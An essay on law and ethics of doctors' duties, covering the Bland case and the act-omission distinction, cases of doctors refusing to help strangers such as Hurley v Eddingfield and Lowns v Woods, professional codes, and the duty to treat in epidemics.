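Lord Goff tried to explain why stopping treatment counts as an omission, just as not starting it does. He compared the doctor with an intruder who maliciously switches off a patient's life-support machine. The two may make exactly the same movement, but Goff held that the doctor lets the patient die by ceasing to hold off a condition the patient already had, which is no different from not starting treatment in the first place. The intruder kills the patient, on this view, because he stops somebody else from holding the condition off.

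### Why the omission was lawful

Classifying Howe's conduct as an omission was not enough to clear him, because a person who has a duty to feed someone and deliberately starves them to death commits murder. Lord Mustill compared Bland's case with *Rex v Gibbins* (1918), in which a helpless person died because the woman caring for them withheld food in order to cause their death. He said the cases were very different ethically, but asked how they differed on the essential facts.

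The judges held that the doctors' duty to treat Bland depended on their right to treat him. Touching a patient's body without consent is normally unlawful. Bland could not consent, and nobody could consent for him, since the English courts had lost that power over adults in 1960, possibly by accident. An earlier House of Lords decision allowed doctors to treat such a patient if the treatment was in his best interests. Feeding Bland met that condition while he might still recover. Once all hope had gone, feeding did him no good, so the doctors no longer had a right to continue it. Without that right, they could have no duty to continue. Browne-Wilkinson went further and said that continuing would be an unlawful assault on Bland.

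Goff asked whether it was in Bland's interests for this treatment to go on prolonging his life, not whether it was in his interests to die. The answer to Goff's question can be "no" even for a man who has nothing to gain from death. Mustill said more bluntly that Bland had "no best interests of any kind". The reasoning therefore applied only to patients whom treatment could not benefit at all, and both Mustill and Browne-Wilkinson declined to say what should happen to a patient with a glimmer of awareness.

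Browne-Wilkinson thought that a doctor who believed in the value of life whatever its quality could reasonably continue the feeding, and that another doctor could just as reasonably stop. Bland's entitlement to food would then depend partly on which consultant he had, which is hard to reconcile with a duty owed to the patient. A railway gatekeeper's duty to shut the gate does not depend on his personal views. Mustill shared some of this unease. He accepted that doctors should settle the diagnosis and the outlook, but he saw no logical reason why their opinion should settle an ethical question.

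None of the judges would have allowed Howe to give Bland a lethal injection. Browne-Wilkinson admitted he found it hard to give a moral reason why a slow death from lack of food should be lawful and a quick one murder. Mustill saw no ethical difference between the two, and feared that the decision would only emphasise the distortions of a law already "morally and intellectually misshapen".

### Fletcher's two questions

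Fletcher (1967), an American law professor, had worked out much of this structure a generation earlier in *Prolonging Life*. He asked why a doctor who turns off a respirator is not in the same legal position as a hired gunman, and answered that it depends on whether turning off the machine is an act or an omission. If it is an act that causes death, the relationship between doctor and patient is irrelevant, because the ban on killing applies to everyone. If it is an omission, the relationship determines whether the doctor is liable, because only people with a duty to help are liable for failing to help.

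The second half of this rule can be harsh on doctors. In Fletcher's example, Dr Brown has been treating a boy, Tim Smith, for pneumonia. One evening the family telephones to say Tim is in critical condition, and Brown decides to carry on with his game of bridge. If Tim dies, Fletcher writes, Brown is liable much as if he had harmed the boy intentionally. Staying away out of mercy would not change his liability.

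Fletcher also explains why lawyers need to ask about relationships when someone is allowed to die but not when someone is killed. Suppose that a helpless old woman starves to death, and that the postman, her hired nurse, her daughter, the bill collector and the telephone operator all knew and could have helped without risk. When somebody has been poisoned, lawyers can begin by asking who caused the death. In the starvation case, that question identifies no one, and all five people were able to help. Lawyers can reduce the list to the nurse and the daughter by asking who had a relationship with the woman that called for help.

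To tell acts from omissions, Fletcher proposes asking whether an ordinary English speaker would say that the person *caused* the harm or *permitted* it. He rejects bodily movement as the test because a driver who sits motionless while his car rolls towards his intended victim is certainly killing him. If a pedestrian holds back a car with bad brakes for a few minutes, then gets tired and steps aside, he permits it to roll into a neighbour's garden. Fletcher argues that a doctor who turns off a hopeless patient's respirator permits a death in the same sense.

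Insulin does not fit the pattern. Fletcher concedes that people would say a doctor who withheld a diabetic's routine injection had caused the patient's death, although withholding it is an omission. Insulin was standard treatment in the 1960s, whereas a respirator still seemed an artificial interruption of the course of nature, an impression he expected to fade. But then beliefs about what doctors normally do already affect the first step, where the doctor's role was supposed to be irrelevant. Psychologists have since tested how far such norms affect what people call a cause.

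On Fletcher's account, how long a doctor must continue treatment depends on what the patient could expect. Few patients have thought about respirators, so their expectations depend on common practice. Fletcher acknowledges that the argument has come "full circle", since whether doctors may turn off respirators depends on what doctors customarily do. He took this as a reason for the profession to develop humane customs. But custom is a weak moral test. If every hospital in a city regularly switched off the ventilators of recovering patients who ran out of money, nobody there could expect anything better, but the doctors would still be wronging them.

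### Whose aid the doctor withdraws

The philosopher Jeff McMahan looked for a way to distinguish killing from letting die that does not depend on custom. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), and later in *The Ethics of Killing*, he asked who was providing the aid and whether it still required anything from them. In his view, if a person will die without further aid from me and I stop giving it, I let that person die, even if stopping takes a deliberate movement. Someone else who removes my aid without my authority kills, and I also kill if I remove aid that no longer depends on me.

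A swimmer who is towing a drowning man to shore and lets go halfway has let him drown, because the rescue still required her effort. If she instead gets him onto the beach and comes back an hour later to roll him into the sea, she has killed him, because the rescue was already complete, even though he would have died without her.

McMahan's account of withdrawing aid gives Lord Goff's result without reference to doctors' duties. The hospital was supplying Bland's food, pump and nursing, and had to keep supplying them every day. McMahan allows one person to withdraw aid on another's behalf, so Howe could withdraw the hospital's aid, but the intruder had supplied none of it.

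The account is harder to apply to a machine that runs by itself. McMahan counts the machine's aid as still in progress if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, who could be using them for something else. Persson and Savulescu (2005) argue in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* that this relies on an unstated moral judgment. Resources properly belong to someone if he may rightfully use them as he likes, so McMahan seems to call withdrawing the aid "letting die" because the provider was entitled to withdraw it.

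Making the distinction between killing and letting die depend on ownership produces some strange results. Imagine two permanently unconscious patients on identical ventilators. The first patient's ventilator belongs to the hospital. The second patient bought his own when he first fell ill, and left no instructions about it. If the hospital's doctor switches off both, McMahan's account suggests that she lets the first patient die and kills the second. Persson and Savulescu have a similar example about fish. On McMahan's view, a man who empties his aquarium onto the floor lets the fish he has bred die, but kills any fish from the sea that has somehow got in among them.

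Persson and Savulescu propose a stricter test. Roughly, you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision, for instance because you were unconscious. By this test, a mother who starves her baby lets it die, since it would also have died if she had been in a coma, though she acts very wrongly. Howe would have let Bland die if he had not replaced the bag of food when it ran out. But he caused the death by having the tube removed, because he changed something that would otherwise have stayed as it was. It doesn't trouble Persson and Savulescu that their test classifies these two ways of stopping differently, because they don't think the distinction matters morally. Anyone who thinks it does, and who agrees with Browne-Wilkinson about the timer, will want to draw it differently.

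Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, defends the view that withdrawing treatment lets the patient die. He points out that "cause" has a broad sense, in which anything that makes the difference between life and death causes the death, and a narrower sense, in which the person must do the harm rather than allow it. A doctor who properly writes an order not to resuscitate a patient may make that difference, yet no one accuses her of killing. In another example, a doctor is stopping a shooting victim's bleeding with her fingers when the man, who is competent to decide, demands that she stop touching him. By taking her fingers out of the wounds, she stops protecting him from the bullets' effects but does not harm him herself.

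Whether we call what the doctor does letting die does not seem to depend on whether we approve of it. She behaves properly in both of Bronner's examples, but suppose the wounded man begs her to stay and she takes her fingers out because she wants her lunch. It still seems natural to say that she let him bleed to death, and that doing so was monstrous.

### Rachels and the reply from the doctor's duty

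Whether an act counts as killing matters much less if killing is no worse than letting die. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked a policy that the American Medical Association adopted in 1973. The policy condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent, if the patient or family decided on it.

Rachels argued first that the policy could be cruel. A man with incurable throat cancer has a few days left, is in pain that no drug can relieve, and asks for an end to it. If his doctor withholds treatment, he may suffer for longer than he would after a lethal injection, even though the doctor withheld it to spare him suffering. The policy could also make life and death depend on something irrelevant. Surgeons at that time sometimes let a baby with Down's syndrome die of a blocked intestine that they could easily have repaired,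 while a baby with the same syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Rachels objected that the decision was really about the syndrome, so the state of the baby's intestine should not settle it.

Rachels used two cases to show why the policy went wrong. Smith drowns his cousin in the bathtub, and Jones watches his own cousin drown there. Rachels reasoned that if letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's defence that he only let the child die should count for something, but it counts for nothing. He concluded that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons. If the illness turns out to have been curable, the decision was equally regrettable whichever method the doctor used.

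A defender of the act-omission distinction can accept that a doctor who deliberately lets a curable patient die may well be as bad as one who poisons him. Unlike a stranger, she owed him treatment, and that duty may be what makes her omission so grave. Comparing the two doctors cannot show whether killing and letting die are equal in themselves, because both doctors have betrayed someone in their care.

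To test this, we have to remove the duty, as Greasley does when she compares a stranger who drowns a child with one who declines an easy rescue. If the killer is worse even when both want the child dead, then the two doctors are morally equal because of what doctors owe their patients, and the act-omission distinction still holds for everyone else.

Rachels would deny that the two strangers differ, and his own example gives him some support. Jones crept into the bathroom in secret, so he was not there to look after the boy, yet he still seems as bad as Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels extends the claim to people who fail to give to famine relief, although he grants that calling this as bad as killing may at first seem wildly implausible. The reply from the doctor's duty will therefore not persuade someone who already agrees with Rachels about strangers. But it does show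 that people can think Dr Brown, at his bridge table, behaved as badly as a poisoner without having to agree with Rachels about strangers.

It also doesn't resolve the case of the man with throat cancer. His doctor no longer has a duty to prolong his life, since he has refused treatment, and concern for his welfare seems to favour the injection. If injecting him is wrong, it must be for some other reason.

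### Whether the reasoning is circular

In *Bland*, the doctor's position seemed both to make the withdrawal of treatment an omission and to determine whether that omission was wrong. If the conduct is an omission because the doctor was *permitted* to stop, then saying that he only let the patient die cannot help to explain why he was permitted. Persson and Savulescu suspect that something like this happened in *Bland*. Had the judges recognised that removing the tube caused the patient's death, they would have had to explain why that was lawful when a lethal injection was murder.

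Suppose a journalist slips into Bland's room the night before Howe is due to stop the feeding, pulls out the tube and disables the pump. Bland dies one day sooner, having felt nothing. By Goff's reasoning, the journalist has killed him. Yet the journalist did Bland no more harm than Howe would have done in the morning; the difference is that he lacked the authority to decide that the feeding should stop.

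In the second case, a consultant switches off the ventilator of a patient who would have recovered within a week, because he has left her money in his will. She has the same authority over the machine as Howe. If we say that she has killed her patient because no decent doctor would have switched it off, we are using the doctor's duties to classify the act, and the charge of circularity is correct. Persson and Savulescu report that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson openly accepts a view of this kind, on which a person lets a patient die only if she was at liberty to behave as she did. On that definition, the starving baby's mother does not let it die, and "letting die" can never be an independent reason to think that conduct is permissible.

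A better answer is that the consultant let her patient die and that this was as bad as murder. In McMahan's terms, she withdrew the hospital's aid while it was in progress. Goff's reasoning allows the same answer, since he says that an omission of this kind is unlawful when it breaches a duty to the patient. This avoids the circle only if she still has authority to run the ventilator when she misuses it. It seems that she does, just as a treasurer who steals from the club's account misuses control she already has, unlike a burglar, who never had any.

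But then the classification makes no difference to how we judge the consultant, since she is as guilty either way. Goff came close to saying that it makes no difference for a doctor who has behaved well either. He wrote that, in the end, stopping treatment may be consistent with a doctor's duty of care, whereas for reasons of policy giving a lethal injection is no part of that duty. This explanation is incomplete, because photographing patients is no part of a doctor's duty either, and it isn't murder. To rule out the injection we need the first half of Fletcher's rule, a prohibition on killing that applies to doctors because it applies to everyone.

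A doctor's duty to treat can end while the prohibition on killing remains. A competent patient can release his doctor from the duty by refusing treatment, and in *Bland* the duty lapsed because treatment had become useless. Neither refusal nor uselessness lifts the prohibition in English law. As Mustill noted, a duellist who killed his challenger could not plead that the victim had consented. So the distinction still matters at the bedside, though less than its defenders might hope. While a doctor has a duty to treat a patient, deliberately failing to do so may be as bad as killing him. Once that duty ends, she may let him die but still may not kill him.

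Whether morality should follow the law here is a separate question. Persson and Savulescu describe a machine that gives a dying patient a drug. His body has adapted to the drug so thoroughly that stopping it would kill him by shock. His doctors discover that the drug is not prolonging his life. In a few minutes he will fall into a final coma, and if they switch the machine off, he will die of shock at the moment the coma would have begun. Persson and Savulescu count switching it off as killing him, because it introduces a new cause of death. Yet it seems permissible, and it would seem right if it made his last minutes even slightly better for him. If killing were always harder to justify than letting die, such a slight benefit should not be enough to justify it.

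A defender can answer that killing is worse because it usually takes something valuable from the victim, and this patient has nothing left to lose. That is plausible, but Bland had nothing left to lose either, so it gives no reason, for his sake, to prefer two weeks without food to an injection. McMahan, who defined the distinction carefully, had similar doubts about its importance. When someone must either kill one person or let two die, he found it hard to believe that the manner of acting on a single occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost. Goff's own argument against the injection concerned other patients. He wrote that once judges allowed doctors to kill in circumstances like these, it would be difficult to find a logical basis for forbidding it in other circumstances.

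## The doctor in the street: strangers who are not yet patients

Anthony Bland was Dr Howe's patient, so nobody disputed that Howe had once had a duty to treat him. A stranger whom a doctor turns away is not a patient, and for most of the twentieth century common-law judges thought that the doctor was therefore as free as anyone else to leave the stranger to die.

### The family doctor who refused to come

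The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Indiana's *Hurley v. Eddingfield* (1901). Eddingfield was a general practitioner in Mace and had been the family physician of a man who fell dangerously ill. A messenger offered Eddingfield his fee and told him that the man was relying on him and that no other doctor could get there in time. No other patient needed Eddingfield at the time, but he refused to go, "without any reason whatever", and the man died.

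Eddingfield argued that he had done nothing unlawful even if every allegation was true. The judges agreed, so the dead man's estate lost its $10,000 claim without a trial.

Justice Baker described Eddingfield's conduct as a refusal to enter into a contract. The estate's lawyers did not claim that doctors had to treat all comers before Indiana began to license them, so they had to show that licensing had created that duty. Baker held that it had not. The licensing act set up examinations and penalties to stop unqualified people from practising. It was "a preventive, not a compulsive, measure", and a doctor who obtained a licence did not promise to practise at all. The lawyers also compared doctors with innkeepers and carriers, who had to serve any traveller able to pay, but Baker dismissed the comparison in one line.

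*Torts: Basic Fluency in a Fundamental Legal Language* (2025), an American casebook, uses *Hurley* to show that lawyers define "special relationship" more narrowly than most people, who would say that a family doctor has one with the family. Fletcher's Dr Brown, who went on playing bridge, was already treating Tim Smith for pneumonia, whereas Eddingfield was not liable because he refused at the outset. This distinction gives a cautious doctor a reason never to make the first visit, much as Lord Lowry feared in *Bland* that doctors would have a reason never to try a treatment.

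Baker's argument about the licence also overlooks that a state, by punishing people who practise without one, reduces the number of people who may lawfully help the sick. Licensed doctors gain customers and status from the ban, and their neighbours come to depend on them. Doctors therefore plausibly owe something in return, as a matter of reciprocity. This argument may show only that the profession as a whole must see that people get care. But when only one doctor can arrive in time, it is hard to see how the profession could do its part unless he goes.

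### The seizure three hundred metres away

Nearly a century later, Australian judges held a doctor liable to a boy he had never met. On the morning of 20 January 1987, Patrick Woods's mother returned from a walk and found him having an epileptic seizure. She sent her son Harry to the ambulance station and her fourteen-year-old daughter Joanna to fetch a doctor. Dr Peter Lowns's surgery was about 300 metres away.

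The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Lowns v. Woods* (1996) records the conversation as the trial judge believed it happened. Joanna said her brother was having a bad fit and they needed a doctor. Lowns told her to bring him down. She said they couldn't, and he told her to get an ambulance. When she answered that they already had an ambulance and needed a doctor, he said, "No, I won't come."

Lowns could have injected Patrick with diazepam (Valium) by about 9.10. Another doctor gave the injection at about 9.27, after the ambulance crew had trouble getting the stretcher into the lift. Patrick suffered brain damage that left him quadriplegic. The trial judge awarded him $3.2 million against Lowns and a specialist who had treated him earlier. The appeal judges cleared the specialist, so Lowns alone had to pay.

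Two of the three appeal judges, Kirby and Cole, found that Lowns had owed Patrick a duty of care. Australian judges at that time asked whether the parties were in a relationship of "proximity", and Cole found three kinds. Lowns was physically close to Patrick, since Joanna had come on foot. The circumstances connected Lowns to Patrick, because Joanna had asked a doctor directly for help and nothing prevented him from helping. His refusal was also closely connected with the injury, since a prompt injection would have ended the seizure before it damaged Patrick's brain.

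Kirby and Cole also relied on a 1938 New South Wales statute. Under it, a doctor committed professional misconduct if he refused, without reasonable cause, to attend someone he had reason to believe urgently needed a doctor, unless he got another doctor to go. Patrick's family could not sue under the statute, but Kirby treated it as evidence of what doctors expected of one another.

Lowns himself gave the most damaging evidence. His defence was that the conversation had never happened, so he could agree in the witness box, with little harm to that defence, that a doctor who received such a request should go. By the time the judge believed Joanna, Lowns had conceded nearly everything else. On appeal, his lawyers argued that it had been reasonable to ask the family to bring the boy to the surgery. This argument was not absurd, since he knew they had an ambulance and had no reason to think it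 would be slow. Cole replied that they should have raised the point at the trial.

Mahoney, the third judge, accepted that any decent person would have gone, but thought his colleagues were inventing a legal duty and applying it to Lowns after the event. Such a duty would need many exceptions. A psychiatrist might be no use to a child having a fit, and a GP might know that a caller telephoned needlessly every week. Parliament could write those exceptions, and a disciplinary body could apply them with discretion, but a judge in a negligence claim could only award damages or refuse them. Once the majority had found a duty, Lowns owed the same damages for staying in his surgery as he would have owed for causing the injury with the wrong drug.

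### Why the two doctors fared differently

Both doctors received an urgent request and could have gone, but Eddingfield behaved worse in most other respects. He knew the patient, had been offered a fee, and had heard that no other doctor could come. Lowns had never heard of the boy he was asked to treat, and he knew that an ambulance was on its way. If the judges had decided the cases by how badly each man behaved, Eddingfield should have lost as well.

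The two cases differed mainly in the law. The short distance made it easy for Lowns to help, but the Indiana judges also accepted that Eddingfield could have reached his patient. The Indiana statute regulated who could practise medicine, while the New South Wales statute also covered which calls a practising doctor had to answer. In the years between, *Donoghue v Stevenson* had allowed strangers to sue for carelessness without a contract. Kirby and Cole could therefore consider how closely Lowns and Patrick were connected, whereas Baker had considered only whether two people had made an agreement.

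The surgery mattered too. If Joanna had recognised Lowns on the beach, without his bag, the statute would still have covered her request, but he would not have had the drug and could have done little more for Patrick than the boy's mother could. A surgery also attracts people who need help. Patrick's mother testified that in later years she had not kept diazepam at home, partly because the family made sure they were always near doctors and hospitals. Her reliance was like that of the travellers on the watchman at the level crossing, except that she relied on the profession and not on any particular doctor.

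### The doctor who drove to the police station

On the evening of 27 April 2002, Dr Leila Dekker was waiting at a dark junction near Roebourne, Western Australia, when a car came towards her at high speed. She pulled out of its way, and it passed behind her, left the road and rolled over. One person died, according to a news report cited in Australian Emergency Law's *Improper professional conduct when a doctor fails to render assistance* (2013). Dekker had no surgery or medical bag at hand, and nobody had asked her for help.

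Dekker had no torch, first aid kit or mobile phone, and described herself as "petrified". She drove straight to the police station to report the crash, without checking on the people in the other car. The station was only a minute or two away, according to Mondaq's *Do doctors have an obligation to be good samaritans*.

In 2013 a disciplinary tribunal found that this was improper professional conduct. A year later the state's Court of Appeal set the finding aside for lack of evidence, according to *Court of Appeal sets aside Tribunal finding of improper conduct* (2015), a notice from Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners. The tribunal had said that doctors have a specific duty to stop at car accidents. The judges, quoted in Australian Emergency Law's *Doctors as good samaritans* (2015), pointed out that such a duty would apply to a doctor taking a taxi home after a long evening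 of drinking, a surgeon on her way to an urgent operation, and a doctor who drove past when an ambulance was already there.

These examples count against a rule without exceptions, but not against a duty to help when one reasonably can. The judges also objected to the lack of proof. A professional duty had to be one that doctors generally accepted in 2002, and the Medical Board had called no expert to say that they did. The two doctors on the tribunal could not use their own opinions in place of that evidence. Nor had the Board proved that Dekker was in a fit state to treat anybody, or that she could have lit the scene with her headlights. As Australian Emergency Law notes, the Board could call better evidence in another case, so the judgment doesn't settle what doctors owe people hurt on the road.

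Comparing Dekker with Lowns would be unfair, because she sent for help by the quickest means she had and he did nothing for Patrick. In Western Australia, any driver involved in an incident that injures somebody must stop and make sure the victims get the help they need. Australian Emergency Law says that Dekker was probably involved in such an incident, but that she got the victims help by going to the police. A driver with no medical training could have done the same. If she owed more because she was a doctor, the extra duty was to do whatever a doctor could have done in the dark, without equipment, in the minutes before the ambulance came.

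### What the professional codes require

Doctors' own codes are stricter than most courts. In the United Kingdom, doctors are regulated by the General Medical Council (GMC), whose *Good medical practice*, in the version that took effect in January 2024, says they must offer help in an emergency. They may take account of their own safety, their competence and whether other care is available. The LMC's *Good medical practice 2024 summary* explains that "must" here means a doctor has to meet the duty or be able to justify not meeting it. Dekker could have tried to justify leaving by pointing to her shock and the nearby police station, but Lowns would have had a much harder time justifying his conduct.

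The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves doctors more freedom in ordinary practice. Its *Principles of medical ethics* let them choose whom to serve "except in emergencies", and its *Prospective Patients* (2022) describes emergency care as an ethical obligation. The AMA also gives doctors considerable room to refuse work they morally object to, but still expects them to provide care in emergencies. By this standard Eddingfield behaved unethically, although the Indiana judges found that he had broken no law.

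The Medical Board of Australia's code, as Panetta (2015) quotes it, lists much the same considerations as the GMC and adds the effect on the doctor's other patients. Under the code, a doctor who starts to help should continue until no longer needed.

Breaching a professional code can lead to discipline, but it does not by itself entitle the victim to compensation. The MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims, states in its advice *The Good Samaritan* that British doctors have no legal obligation to assist in an emergency outside their employment contracts. Off-duty doctors are also hard to identify. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *The Good Samaritan* describes a full theatre where an actor collapsed backstage and a cast member asked for a doctor, but nobody came forward. There may have been no doctor in the audience, or several may have chosen not to respond.

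The legal scholar Kevin Williams has argued that the common law should recognise a duty of "medical rescue", which would require doctors and other health professionals to give emergency treatment to anyone nearby in immediate need, including strangers. He relies on both *Lowns* and an English appeal decision, as well as professional ethics, public expectations and human rights. English judges have not adopted the proposal. *A Critical Analysis of the Legal Subject* (Binti Sahri, 2024) still describes English tort law as imposing no duty to rescue, however safe and easy the rescue.

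A duty limited to immediate, nearby needs would answer part of Mahoney's complaint, because it would exclude most of the needless calls he had in mind. His complaint about damages is harder to answer. A doctor who refuses out of laziness may owe nothing if the patient recovers and millions if the patient doesn't, although the refusal was equally bad. Drivers face the same kind of luck, and insurance spreads the cost, so this may not be a decisive reason to exempt doctors. But a law that applied only to health professionals would also need a reason for requiring more of them than of other people who could help.

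### Three grounds for a professional duty

Rulli and Millum offer such a reason in *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (2014). They distinguish a duty's force, meaning how much sacrifice it can require, from its scope, meaning which cases it covers. They doubt that philosophers have settled either for the duty of easy rescue. Suppose a man can save a child on a railway track only by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must, though this is not a small sacrifice. There are also so many cheap ways to save a life somewhere in the world that it is unclear how many a person has to take.

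Thomas Douglas observes in a commentary on the paper that the duty of easy rescue applies to health professionals too. A professional duty therefore has to add something to it. Rulli and Millum think it adds force. Firefighters may have to risk their lives, but not to spend their own money. Doctors rarely have to risk their lives but may have to give their own time and resources, including off duty.

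Rulli and Millum also limit the professional duty to emergencies in the profession's own field. Outside it, professionals have the same duties as everyone else. Lifeguards have a stronger duty than other people to save swimmers, but not to save people from burning buildings, and doctors have a stronger duty to the sick than to the drowning.

They base the professional duty on the profession's history, an implicit contract between the profession and society, and each member's voluntary decision to join. These grounds differ in strength. A long tradition of helping strangers shows what people expect of doctors, but its age alone doesn't create a duty. The history is also mixed, since it includes doctors like Eddingfield, who refused to treat a dying man.

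Baker denied that there was an implicit contract when he said that a licence was only permission to practise. The argument from reciprocity supports Rulli and Millum against him. Doctors receive an exclusive right to do certain work, and the public often pays for their costly training, so it would be strange if they owed the public nothing more than competent treatment of the patients they chose to accept. But how much they owe is uncertain. A doctor who has worked in a public hospital for forty years might reasonably think that she has already given the public enough in return for her training.

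Her decision to join gives her better reason to think that the duty binds *her*, and it answers the complaint that the shepherd could make when the council appointed him gatekeeper. But agreeing to be a doctor commits her only to whatever the role includes, so we still need to know whether it includes helping strangers on the pavement. The codes help settle this, because someone who joins a profession that publicly requires its members to help in emergencies can hardly say later that this was not part of the bargain. The three grounds work best together, since history and the public bargain determine what the role requires and the doctor's choice explains why she has to do it.

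A role can also limit what a doctor owes to strangers. In *The R.M.O. and Emergency Calls from outside* (1908), a hospital doctor recalls being told that a man had hanged himself in a nearby house. The doctor was trying to locate a farthing that a child had swallowed, and the child was having difficulty breathing, so he thought it clear that he could not leave. He added that some hospitals had rules against their resident doctors attending certain calls, presumably even when they were free. Rulli and Millum would support his decision to stay, since they think that doctors may favour their own patients up to a point, even if their time would do more good elsewhere. A flat ban on leaving the building is harder to defend when nobody inside needs the doctor and a man is dying nearby.

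### Whether being able to help is enough

A simpler explanation of why doctors must help strangers is that they are able to. On this view, the duty comes from having the skill or equipment to help, and a medical job is only a sign that someone has it. The article *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing electronic health records?* states that a person must rescue someone in an accident-like emergency if the rescuer is part of the situation and able to give proper help, nobody else is more capable, and the rescue does not require sacrificing anything of equal moral value. Under this rule, a doctor on an aeroplane must treat a passenger who has a heart attack, but so must anyone else who is the most capable person on board.

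The rule gives sensible results when the person with the higher rank has less of the relevant skill. Australian Emergency Law (2017) points out that paramedics use their emergency skills every working day, whereas some doctors have not done emergency work for a long time. If a paramedic and a skin specialist are on the same flight, the paramedic should take charge. The GMC also lets doctors consider their own competence, so capacity matters on any view, and the disagreement is about whether the role matters too.

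Suppose that a surgeon retired last month and gave up her licence. On her flight home the man across the aisle starts choking, and only she knows how to clear his airway. She could not decently refuse because she is no longer a doctor. Those who emphasise the role can agree that she must help, since it will take her ten minutes and everyone has a duty of easy rescue, so the case is weaker evidence for capacity than it looks. To tell the views apart, we need cases in which helping takes a greater sacrifice than the general duty requires. If the man with the sports car really must give it up, the general duty already requires large sacrifices when a life is at stake, and such cases are hard to find.

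The burden can also build up over many small rescues. Suppose a carpenter lives next door to Lowns's surgery. His daughter has epilepsy, a hospital has taught him how to stop her seizures, and he keeps the drug she needs at home. He can treat a seizure as well as a GP could. If Joanna knocks at his door because the surgery is shut, he must go with her, and it would be dreadful to refuse because he was watching television.

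But suppose word spreads and worried families begin to knock every few days. After a few months the carpenter could fairly tell them that he wants his evenings back and that they should make other arrangements. Lowns could share his calls with a colleague or close his practice, but while he is the doctor on duty, he can't refuse an urgent call just because he has already answered plenty that month.

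The carpenter may also let his supply of the drug run out once his daughter no longer needs it, but a GP who lets his emergency bag go empty has failed in his duty even before anyone asks for help. Capacity cannot easily explain this difference, because if people have to help only when they are able, a GP who can no longer help has no duty to breach. Defenders of the capacity view could add a general duty to stay able to help, but that would also require the carpenter to keep medicine for strangers, which seems too demanding.

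By this test, an off-duty doctor is more like the carpenter than like a GP at work. The judges in *Dekker* thought it obvious that a doctor who had been out drinking need not attend a crash, and they did not suggest that she should have stayed sober in case there was one. A doctor who got drunk while on call would not be excused in this way. Rulli and Millum may therefore overstate how much the professional role adds to a doctor's duties in the street. A passing doctor's duty to a stranger seems to come mostly from the general duty of easy rescue and her unusual ability to perform it. That would also explain why the codes excuse a doctor who lacks the relevant competence.

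The case of a doctor who swims well tests the limit on scope. She is on the beach when a swimmer gets into trouble beyond the rocks, and the lifeguard is busy with somebody else. The tourist beside her swims as well as she does, and her medical degree gives her no more reason than him to go. Once someone has brought the swimmer ashore, not breathing, it is her job rather than the tourist's to take over. Capacity is enough to explain both judgments, because she and the tourist swim equally well but only she is a doctor.

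The two views diverge when the harm is less serious. Suppose one bather has dislocated a shoulder on the sand, and another is stranded on a sandbank, cold and frightened but safe until a boat arrives in an hour. Helping either would take up the doctor's afternoon. Many people would expect her to treat the shoulder, but would think it kind but optional to swim out with a blanket. Rulli and Millum can explain the difference, since only the shoulder is a medical problem. Someone who appeals to capacity alone has to say that the injured bather's need is greater. That explanation fails if the stranded bather is cold enough to be in equal need, though it is less clear that people would still feel any difference in that case.

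If the capacity to help were enough to create a duty, people without the role would owe as much as doctors with the same skills. The carpenter could not turn away people who needed his skills, and the surgeon would keep her duties even after giving up her salary and licence. Anyone who took a first aid course would acquire new burdens, so people who wanted to avoid them would have a reason not to learn. Requiring everyone to learn first aid might help, but the same reasoning would then seem to require people to learn more advanced skills as well.

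The argument would also apply outside medicine. In *Lowns*, Mahoney doubted that the law of negligence could show whether a person with "goods or skill" must use them to benefit another. If capacity alone obliges a doctor with a drug that would stop a seizure to help, it also obliges a grocer with food that would save a starving man. Rulli and Millum raise a similar worry about medical researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, who could cheaply treat many sick people outside their studies.

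Someone who thinks the duty to help depends on capacity could reply by limiting how much help each person owes over a lifetime. Capable people would have to help in the emergencies they meet until they had done their fair share. This would free the carpenter's evenings, but it would also let a GP who had done more than his share refuse to go when Joanna knocked.

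## The doctor in an epidemic: how much danger a role can demand

Dr Lowns would have lost part of a morning by going to help Patrick Woods, whereas a doctor who treats patients in an epidemic can die as a result. The duty of easy rescue can't require anyone to take that risk, since it covers only help that involves little risk or sacrifice for the rescuer. If doctors must risk their lives when a passer-by need not, something about the job has to explain the difference.

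In its first code of ethics (1847), the American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors to keep treating the sick during an epidemic "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". Doctors had not always stayed during earlier epidemics. Bösenberg and Ueckermann (2026) note in *Pandem-ethics* that the Roman physician Galen fled Rome during the Antonine plague, and that Venice passed laws in 1382 forbidding doctors to abandon their duties. Around 600 civilian doctors in the United States died in the influenza pandemic of 1918–19.

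*Ethics, Pandemics, and the Duty to Treat* (Malm, May and colleagues, 2008) describes how the AMA dropped the passage about epidemics in 1957 and quietly withdrew the remaining references from its published opinions in 1977, when many people believed that medicine had beaten infectious disease.

### From AIDS to COVID-19

The first reports of AIDS came four years later. Doctors disputed whether they had to expose themselves to a disease that was then lethal and poorly understood, according to *Pandemic Ethics and the Duty of Care* (2022), by the American Medical Association's ethics council, which cites the philosopher John Arras's essay *The Fragile Web of Responsibility* (1988). In *Not Saints, But Healers*, Annas (1988) wrote that under American law, health professionals in private practice had no duty to treat AIDS patients except in specific situations.

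Doctors' conduct in past epidemics did not settle the question either. Zuger and Miles (1987), in *Physicians, AIDS, and Occupational Risk*, noted that many doctors stayed with plague victims at considerable risk, but others did not. They also argued that a patient's right to health care is mainly a claim against society, so it doesn't show that any particular doctor must provide it. They thought a duty to treat might instead come from understanding medicine as a moral enterprise.

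The dispute became less heated as researchers learned how HIV spread and how to prevent infection. Fear of HIV had never closely matched the danger. Civaner and Arda (2008), in *Can "presumed consent" justify the duty to treat infectious diseases?*, report that health workers feared HIV more than hepatitis B, although hepatitis B passes more easily from patient to carer. HIV was more likely to kill, carried more stigma and had no vaccine.

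SARS, a respiratory disease that spread largely inside hospitals, revived the argument in 2003. Health workers made up slightly less than half of Toronto's 182 cases, and three of them died. Some staff refused to come to work and lost their jobs. Ebola was far deadlier. *A Duty to treat?* (Swazo, Talukder and Ahsan, 2020) reports that 830 health workers caught it during the African outbreak and 488 of them died.

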